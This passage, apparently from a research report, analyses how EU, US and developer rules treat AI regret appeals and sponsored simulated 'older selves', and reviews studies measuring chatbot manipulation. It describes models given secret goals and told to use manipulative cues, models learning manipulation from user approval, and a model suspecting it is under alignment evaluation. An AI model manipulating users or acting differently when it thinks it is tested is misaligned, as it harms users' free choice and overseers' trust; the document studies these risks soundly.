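Subliminal techniques mostly use stimuli that people can't consciously perceive, such as images flashed too quickly to notice. Neither case involves such stimuli. But the Commission also lists misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. An app that shows the 24-year-old only one future might be doing this.

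Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice. A regret appeal could qualify, since people often overestimate how much regret they will feel. *Recital 29*, which explains the ban in the EU AI Act, includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, so an appeal could qualify even if the user can see what the app is doing. The law's definition of manipulation is therefore broader than the philosophical view that manipulation must be hidden.

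Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. "You will regret leaving" states a guess as a fact, and "I'm still glad I bought it" describes a purchase that nobody made. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to scam people. The 24-year-old knows that she is talking to a simulation, so the case that she is being deceived is weaker. A label reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission's guidelines do not rule out that people can be deceived despite one.

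Manipulation can be forbidden even if nobody intended it. A model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from people who rated manipulative answers highly. If a companion app's model learned that talk of regret keeps users chatting, the company couldn't defend itself just by showing that no employee wrote those messages. It would have a better defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken suitable steps to prevent harm.

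The guidelines make a similar allowance for false statements that a model produces by accident. To qualify, the company should have warned users about the system's limits, built in safeguards, and not deployed the system in a sensitive area such as health or education. The excuse would therefore be harder to use for a university's recruitment chatbot than for a general-purpose assistant.

### Did it distort the decision?

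A minor influence is not enough. The European Commission says that to make an informed decision, a person needs to understand the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. The sponsored older self hides from the 24-year-old that a seller paid for its enthusiasm. The user leaving the companion app is much better informed because he knows what he is being asked to do, and he can close the app.

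The Commission borrows part of its test from consumer law, where a practice can be unlawful if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision, even without proof that it changed anyone's. Accurate information can also mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. For example, quoting a true regret rate for only one of two options could count as misleading. When a system tailors its message to one person, the regulator may consider the effect on that person rather than on an average consumer.

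The regulator would still need some evidence that the technique works, and the guidelines refer to scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects. Published research would not help much, because the experiment with single older selves was too small and the one on farewells measured only extra chatting. A company's own tests could be more useful. If the company had compared several messages and kept the one about regret because it raised sales, its records would show both the effect and the reason for using that message.

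### How much harm is significant?

Many regret appeals would escape the ban because they don't do enough harm. The Act covers physical, psychological and financial harm, and the European Commission would have regulators consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The recital also mentions harm that accumulates over time, so small harms can add up.

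In one example from the guidelines, a companion app could break the ban because it uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. In another, an app that seems human and keeps users more engaged does not break the ban, because it uses no other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A single "you will regret leaving" message looks much closer to the second example, but a company would be at greater risk of breaking the ban if it sent such messages every night to someone who had stopped seeing his friends.

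For the older self, the harm would mainly be the loss of €4,000, which might be significant for someone with no savings but trivial for someone rich. If the course turned out to be good, there might be no financial harm, even though the seller had deceived her. Harm is even harder to judge in the choice between a job and graduate school, because she may come to value whichever life she leads.

In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, Article 5 of the Act requires process harm and also outcome harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, so it does not ban subliminal influence in itself. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The chatbot falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

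### Vulnerable users

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if there is also a substantial distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision because, according to the European Commission, these people are already less able to protect themselves.

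A companion app for teenagers would face a stricter test, because harm that regulators might accept for adults can count as significant for children. The guidelines treat everyone under 18 as a child and give the example of a system that imitates human emotions, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it.

The 24-year-old's age wouldn't qualify her, but unemployment or heavy debt might if the system exploited it. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. This excludes many of the people most likely to use a companion app, although exploiting their loneliness could still break Article 5(1)(a).

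### What the EU still allows

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which can appeal to emotions as well as reason. The European Commission expects a lawful persuader to be open about the system's aims, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people free to evaluate it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that an emotional appeal falls outside the ban if it is transparent and accurate.

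An assistant could therefore give the 24-year-old accurate regret rates for both options, or simulate both futures at her request. It would be more suspect if the assistant secretly chose when to show her either one. The Commission's examples of manipulation include a system that covertly detects consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

The ban became enforceable in August 2025. About six months later, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series reported that no authority had announced any action under the ban.

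### Consumer law has a lower threshold

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. Even without significant harm, a practice can be unlawful if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision she would not otherwise have made.

This fits the sponsored older self very well. A reasonable buyer would want to know that the seller had paid for the recommendation, and the regulator wouldn't have to show that the course was bad. The companion app is a harder case, because leaving a chat doesn't look like a purchase. But under guidance the Commission issued in 2021, continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, so a misleading or aggressive attempt to keep someone in a paid or advertising-funded app could be covered.

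Data protection law may also apply, since simulating a user's older self requires her photograph, goals and perhaps her voice. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that companies must process personal data fairly and avoid manipulative wording or design when people make choices about their data. These requirements would help protect her if the app pressed her to upload more about herself, but less so if it tried to sell her a course using data she had willingly provided.

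On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act*, arguing that the old rules predate the attention economy and personalisation. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". Similar wording in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that existing consumer and data protection law covers.

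The proposal would blacklist designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The proposal would also extend the description of vulnerable consumers to people whose judgment is impaired by a serious misfortune. A company that used regret to sell something to a recently bereaved user might then face a stricter test than it would with an average customer.

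It is less clear how the proposal would apply to conversation. A hard-to-find button is obviously part of an interface, but a sentence that a model writes for one user might not be. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal can protect consumers dealing with AI agents. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also notes that the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on personalised advertising contains no such ban.

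The proposed Digital Fairness Act could also reach companion apps through rules on addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) report in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that it and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Such rules could well cover messages that keep people from logging off. Both acts are still proposals, and Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

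### The Code of Practice for large models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks developers must assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

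The Code covers large-scale manipulation and manipulation of people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer that follows it has to consider whether its model could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, particularly through long conversations in which people don't notice the influence. One companion app's farewell or one sponsored career course would fall well below that level. The Code might still help indirectly if it led developers to test how well their models persuade people.

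### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a law written decades before chatbots existed. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

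Hiding the payment behind the older self would probably count as deception, which doesn't require proof of substantial injury. Since 2024, an FTC rule has also banned testimonials that falsely suggest a real customer used a product. A simulated older self that says it is glad it bought a course has never used the course, but a clear "simulation" label might keep the testimonial within the rule.

"You will regret leaving" is harder to challenge legally. A company could argue that reasonable users take it as a figure of speech, and a few extra minutes of chatting is a minor injury. The FTC's 2022 report on *dark patterns*, designs that trick or pressure people into choices, does cover a similar tactic called confirmshaming, in which a company makes people feel ashamed of declining. But the FTC's largest dark-pattern case concerned subscriptions. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to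 settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

States can go further. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface that substantially undermines people's autonomy or choice. But the definition mainly governs whether people have validly consented to the use of their data, so the law would not make every manipulative sales message illegal.

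California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that the companion is not human and to have a procedure for responding to users who may harm themselves.

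As enacted, neither law bans a chatbot from using guilt or regret to keep someone talking. An early version of the California bill would have restricted attempts to increase engagement, but legislators removed that provision. A chatbot might therefore give a teenager in California the legally required reminder to take a break, then tell him he will regret taking one. Other states have been writing their own rules, so what is forbidden can depend on where the user lives.

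### What developers tell their models

AI developers' rules can forbid a statement without proof that it caused harm. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and it treats Claude's reluctance to disclose how it is influencing someone as a warning sign.

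Under these rules, Claude could mention regret to the 24-year-old if it had evidence that people like her tended to feel it, but it could not honestly tell her that she *will* regret not applying. Playing her older self would be permissible, because the constitution does not count role-play that a user has set up as lying. A secret sales pitch during the role-play would not be, because a business using Claude may not turn it against the interests of the people it is talking to. Under the constitution, people should also return to Claude because it is useful to them, not because they feel compelled to. The companion app's farewell is hard to reconcile with that.

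The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. This would cover a model that had started using regret to keep people chatting. It applies less clearly to the sponsored older self, because the agenda is that of the company paying for it.

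These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but a model may not always comply. They also don't constrain companion apps built on another company's model, or on a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

Developers also publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, choosing to address it instead through the Model Spec, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. Neither framework is designed to catch individual cases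 of manipulation, such as a single sales pitch.

### The two cases compared

The table shows how the main rules would probably apply to adult users. These are judgments, since no court has decided either case.

| Rule | "You will regret leaving" | Secretly sponsored older self | Is proof of harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Only in serious cases, such as dependence | Possibly, if the loss is large | Yes, significant harm must be at least reasonably likely |
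| Current EU consumer law | Possibly | Very likely | No, but it must be likely to affect a commercial decision |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Probably, if the message counts as part of the interface | Probably | No |
| FTC rules on deception | Doubtful | Likely | No, but it must be likely to mislead people about something important |
| FTC rules on unfairness | Doubtful | Possibly | Yes, substantial injury |
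| California's SB 243 | No | No | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's constitution | Forbidden unless accurate and relevant | Forbidden | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Forbidden if the model is pursuing its own agenda | Less clear | No |

The seller could weaken the case against it by disclosing the payment. The older self would then resemble an ordinary advertisement, and under the recital to the AI Act, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. A regulator who still objected would have to show that the invented memory misled the 24-year-old even though she knew who had paid for it.

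## Can evaluations detect these appeals and their effects?

A developer that forbids its model to exaggerate regret needs a test to find out whether the model complies. Some tests measure a model's *propensity* to manipulate by counting how often it uses *manipulative cues*, which are recognisable tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Other tests measure *efficacy*, or how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk to the model. Google DeepMind has measured both propensity and efficacy, which roughly correspond to process harm and outcome harm respectively.

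### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In each country they ran studies on public policy, finance and health. People considered a policy proposal, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements.

Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group talked for at least five exchanges with a model that had a secret goal, such as getting them to favour the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. The second group's model also had a secret goal, but the researchers didn't instruct it to manipulate people and told it not to deceive them or invent information. The third group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a model.

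Afterwards, people rated their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give part of a bonus to a campaign group. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but people learned this only at the end, so they believed they were spending real money.

A language model acting as a judge then searched the policy conversations for eight cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of individual replies when the model being judged had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when that model had only a secret goal. If cues were scattered at random, the 8.8 per cent rate would mean that about 37 per cent of five-reply conversations contained at least one. The true share is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in some conversations.

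### More manipulation, little more persuasion

The table shows seven of the twelve outcomes, with percentages calculated from the published counts. The rows about changing sides or switching cover only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Secret goal only | Secret goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
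| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy studies, the share of replies with cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but this made no clear difference to any outcome. Across all three subjects, the two versions of the model differed by more than chance would explain on three of the twelve outcomes, two in health and one in finance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more cues does not necessarily make a model more successful.

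Manipulation may still have had some added effect. The version with instructions did at least slightly better on all twelve outcomes, which would be surprising if the instructions had no effect, although many of the outcomes come from the same people and so aren't independent. The policy studies are also consistent with a modest effect, since the difference between the two versions in the share of people who changed sides could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +10 percentage points.

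The comparison with the cards is harder to interpret because no group talked to a model that was simply trying to help. Some of the extra change could have come from having a conversation at all. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this for finance, where people could discuss technical details with the model.

The cards themselves worked best in health, where they were reviews from a focus group. One reviewer reported falling asleep within 15 minutes. The researchers think that reviews may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards. A simulated older self also gives first-person testimony, so this explanation is worth testing, but the three topics differed in too many other ways to show that the reviews made the difference.

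Outcomes in India also differed clearly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested regret appeals only on Americans could therefore be wrong about how they work elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues were associated with more persuasion. People changed less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more when the model blamed another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But the researchers did not randomly assign individual cues. A model might use appeals to fear because the person is already resisting, and that resistance would also explain the lack of change. The researchers also ran many of these tests without adjusting for how many they ran. For both reasons, the pattern is weak evidence that warning the 24-year-old about regret would backfire.

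### Which cue would catch "You will regret this"?

The eight cues are appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, blaming or maligning another group, raising doubt about the user's surroundings, and raising doubt about the user's own perception. None is called regret, so the table gives the closest match for each of four messages. The verdicts are interpretations of the published definitions, since nobody has run these messages through the judge.

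| What the 24-year-old reads | Closest cue | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| "You will regret not applying" | Appeal to fear | Probably, if the judge thinks it exaggerates |
| "Apply tonight or you'll always regret it," when the deadline is months away | False urgency | Yes |
| A sad 54-year-old self: "I still wish I had applied" | Appeal to fear | Doubtful |
| A smiling 54-year-old self: "I loved every year of it" | False promises | Probably not |

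An appeal to fear stirs up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating a real danger or inventing one. "You will regret not applying" fits this definition if the 24-year-old's actual chance of regret is small. It fits the definition of an appeal to guilt less well. That definition covers failing to act, but it requires the target to feel that she is behaving badly or harmfully, and there is nothing wrong with taking a job.

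The smiling older self would probably match none of the eight cues. A false promise tempts someone with a good outcome that the speaker cannot ensure and that is highly unlikely. The system can't ensure a happy career, but one isn't highly unlikely after graduate school. The older self also presents it as a memory, so it may not look like a promise. A warm conversation about a good life also need not involve fear, blame, urgency or doubt.

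The evaluation covered only text. A judge reading a transcript would see the words "I loved every year of it" but would not know that they were spoken by the user's own face, aged thirty years, in her own voice. Akbulut and colleagues leave audio and video to future research, along with settings such as companionship and mental health.

### How reliable is the judge?

Akbulut and colleagues checked the judge against labels from university experts on manipulation and persuasion. On clear examples, it was right 94.8 per cent of the time. On a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched people's labels only 57.3 per cent of the time.

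The human raters may have been part of the problem. In a small exercise on the harder set, the judge agreed with experts more than ordinary raters did, but agreement was low in both cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and about −0.05 between the experts and ordinary raters.

Warnings of regret would often be hard to assess, because the transcript doesn't contain the necessary facts. To decide whether "You will regret not applying" exaggerates, a judge would need data on how many people in the 24-year-old's position come to regret not applying. The researchers validated the judge only on public policy, so they did not count cues in the finance and health studies. A developer would have to validate it again before using it on career advice.

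A cheaper method is to have a second language model play the user. Akbulut and colleagues tried this too, and the judge flagged 22.3 per cent of replies from the model with only a secret goal, compared with 8.8 per cent in conversations with real people. They think simulated users behave differently from real ones. A developer that tests only with simulated users could therefore overestimate how often its model manipulates people. The simulations also suggest that the judge rarely flags ordinary helpful conversation by mistake, since it flagged just 1.9 per cent of replies when the model's only instruction was to help the user decide.

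### Detecting a tactic and predicting its effect

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether programs that detect manipulation can also estimate how much people change their minds. They built a dataset called PUPPET from conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 adults in the US and UK. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with the model for five to ten exchanges. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging unnecessary spending. Others had a beneficial hidden aim, such as pointing out cheaper options, and the rest had no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a related statement.

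The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using the instructions from four earlier detection systems, which produced nine scores. Eight had no reliable relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a rating from 1 to 5 of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of 0.137 with belief change, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.1 about nine times in ten.

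Detectors could identify these appeals accurately and still produce these results. Suppose half of a set of conversations contain a warning about regret, the other half contain salary figures, and both kinds move people by 10 points on average. A perfect detector would find every warning, but its output would not predict who changed their mind more, because honest information changes minds too.

An appeal's effect also depends on the listener. "You will regret not applying" might persuade the undecided 24-year-old to apply but have no effect on a friend who signed a job contract last week. A detector should give both conversations the same score because the words are the same, but predicting the effect also requires information about the person.

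Shen and colleagues therefore gave four language models the statement, the person's first rating and the whole conversation, and asked them to predict the final rating directly. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at about 0.38 to 0.46, and GPT-4o did best. These results are clearly better than the detectors', though the two aren't strictly comparable because the researchers compared the detectors' results with the size of the change, regardless of direction.

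The predictions were still not very accurate. GPT-4o's typical error (the root mean square) was 20 points. Ignoring the conversations and predicting the average change for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22, and Llama-3.1-70B did hardly any better. Two of the four models overestimated how much people change, although the abstract describes the models as systematically underestimating it. The actual average was a rise of 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and Llama 6.1.

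Some of the models' success may also have come from easy clues. The transcripts include people's replies, so a model could use comments such as "that makes sense". The first rating helps too, because a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up. A prediction based only on the first rating would show how much the conversation added, but Shen and colleagues don't report one. Adding people's age, personality and values did not consistently improve the predictions.

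PUPPET also has a list of 17 manipulative tactics. Regret isn't among them, but the list would be better than Google DeepMind's cues for detecting the smiling older self, because it includes invoking an inspiring future and telling a vivid story about someone just like the listener. However, both descriptions also fit a real graduate who truthfully tells the 24-year-old how much she enjoyed her course.

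### Benchmarks for dark patterns

Benchmarks give every model the same prompts, so they are quick to rerun on each new model. *DarkBench* (2025) applies the idea of dark patterns to chatbots. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts in six categories and used other language models to judge the replies. The categories include sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and tactics for keeping users engaged. A companion app's "You will regret leaving" might well count as one of those tactics.

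*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) expanded the approach to 10 categories with 24 subcategories and tested nearly 40 models on 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. It reports significant risks of manipulation in how reasoning models display their thinking to users. That could matter for forecasts of regret, because a guess may look better founded when it follows several paragraphs of apparent deliberation.

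Neither benchmark measures whether anyone changes their mind. Akbulut and colleagues also describe *DarkBench* as a single-turn test, in which the model answers one prompt. Over half an hour, a simulated older self might describe only the good parts of one career without saying anything objectionable in any single reply.

### Regret in real conversations

Real users sometimes return to a chatbot to complain that they regret following its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such complaints in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They were studying what they call disempowerment, in which someone comes away with false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

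To protect privacy, software read the conversations. A small language model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model then rated how far the user in each remaining conversation was handing personal decisions over to Claude. If the rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that the user had acted against their values, including statements of regret such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said".

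The software found such signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of around 50, users had sent messages that Claude had written or coached to people such as romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it immediately, and some felt the message hadn't sounded like them.

This figure doesn't measure how often regret appeals work, because the researchers didn't check whether Claude had used one. It probably also understates how often people regret acting on a chatbot's advice, because the software could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Nobody knows what proportion of people who regret their actions do this, but if it were one in twenty, the true share would be twenty times higher, or 0.36 per cent.

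The software's mistakes add to the uncertainty. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. An error of one level can confuse "mild" with "moderate", and that distinction determined whether the software checked for regret at all.

Other users had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged, such as conspiracy theories. The software found signs of this in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and most of these users still held the false belief. A measure based on regret would therefore miss many of the people a chatbot had misled most thoroughly.

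Users' regret revealed a problem that their immediate reactions would have hidden. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. The share was much lower for conversations in which users had already acted against their values, and often said they regretted it. People may like being told what to do until they see the result, so training a model on immediate approval could encourage advice that users later regret.

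### Can later regret serve as a measure?

Evaluators can ask people whether they regret a choice. This lets people judge with hindsight, and evaluators don't have to agree on a definition of manipulation first. But one person's regret is weak evidence about the assistant that advised her, because luck also affects how choices turn out. The 24-year-old might follow sensible advice to enrol and regret it only because the department closed in her second year.

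Researchers can account for luck by randomly assigning people to an assistant that warns about regret or one that gives only facts. Departments should then close about equally often for both groups. If 12 per cent of the first group later regret their choice and 9 per cent of the second do, the warnings would have caused about three extra cases of regret per hundred people, though researchers couldn't identify which cases those were. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,600 people per group, by the formula used earlier for older selves.

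The same comparison can reveal influence that people don't notice. If more people apply after the warnings, the warnings had an effect, even if every applicant believes she made up her own mind. The follow-up should therefore ask people whether they regret their choice, rather than whether they regret listening to the assistant. Someone who doesn't realise that the assistant influenced her can still say whether she regrets her choice, but would have no reason to say that she regrets listening to it.

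Researchers would also have to contact everyone they assigned, including people who stopped using the assistant. Counting only those who come back would repeat the mistake in the cervical screening trial, where the women who returned a questionnaire were probably keener on screening to begin with. People with strong regrets might be especially likely to complain or to avoid the subject.

Adaptation is harder to deal with. People grow attached to the lives they chose, so two assistants could produce equally low rates of regret even if one had steered hundreds of people into worse careers. Asking people about regret sooner would reach them before they adapt, but they would know less about how the choice had turned out.

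A developer that relied on complaints in chats would also hear mostly about regret over actions rather than inaction. Someone who sends an embarrassing message can see the damage the same evening and return to the conversation to say so. If an assistant talks someone out of applying, that person sees no immediate damage and may not wonder about the decision until years later.

A high rate of later regret is a good reason to investigate a model, but training models to keep the rate low would be risky, because a model could lower it by having a simulated older self keep reassuring people that they chose well, whether or not they did.

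### Checks designed for these appeals

A more direct test would have the system simulate two older selves for each of 200 user profiles, one who went to graduate school and one who took a job instead. Raters who don't know the purpose of the test would then pick the one in each pair who sounds more content. If they chose the graduate in 120 of the 200 pairs, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large only about 6 times in 1,000.

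One option may really be better for most people, so an imbalance isn't always a fault. Testers could therefore repeat the exercise with one change, such as telling the model that a university sponsors the service. If the simulated graduates became happier while the profiles stayed the same, the sponsorship would be the cause.

A system could pass this test by making every future a good one, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues told theirs to do. Testers should also count how often the simulated futures turn out badly. If a fifth of students drop out of a course, about 20 of every 100 simulated older selves who enrolled should have dropped out. A system that never produces a dropout gives users a false picture of the risk, even if it treats both options equally.

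These tests should look like ordinary use because models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

For regret appeals, testers can compare what the model says with how often people actually feel regret. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the average of

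(f − o)²

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose 30 per cent of people in the 24-year-old's position regret not applying.

| What the assistant says | f | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "You will regret not applying" | 1 | 0.3 × 0² + 0.7 × 1² = 0.70 |
| "You won't regret it" | 0 | 0.3 × 1² + 0.7 × 0² = 0.30 |
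| "About 30 per cent of people like you regret it" | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 |

The confident warning scores worst by far. This check works only where someone has measured regret among similar people, which is easier for a common operation than for a career. Without such data, testers can still check whether the model labels its claim a guess. They should also check that it gives the regret rate for the other option and that any survey it cites exists.

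Listeners may not take "you will" literally, so testers should also ask them before and after the conversation how likely they think regret is. Suppose the 24-year-old's estimate rises from 35 to 80 per cent after a warning, while a friend's rises from 5 to 30 per cent after hearing the real figure. Both estimates change a lot, but only the friend's becomes more accurate. Measures of belief change, including those in the Google DeepMind and PUPPET studies, don't show this difference. Checking accuracy comes close to what Noggle's account of manipulation requires, because it shows whether the assistant has left someone with a mistaken belief.

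Testers can also check whether a user would make the same choice if she knew how the system worked. At the end of the PUPPET study, Shen and colleagues told people about the model's hidden aim and asked whether it was morally wrong. They could also have asked people to rate their belief again. For a simulated older self, testers could explain that the developer had told it to be happy, or that a university was paying, and then ask the user to choose again. If many people changed back, the missing information had probably affected their decision.

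Finally, testers can contact people a few weeks later to see whether their choices have held. A decision that lasts only as long as the conversation may reflect the pressure of the moment, although the effects of other arguments fade too, as they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. Testers should therefore compare these people with others who heard the same facts without the regret appeal or the older self. They should also ask the 24-year-old again before she turns down the job and pays a deposit, because after that she may stick with graduate school to avoid the expense of changing course.
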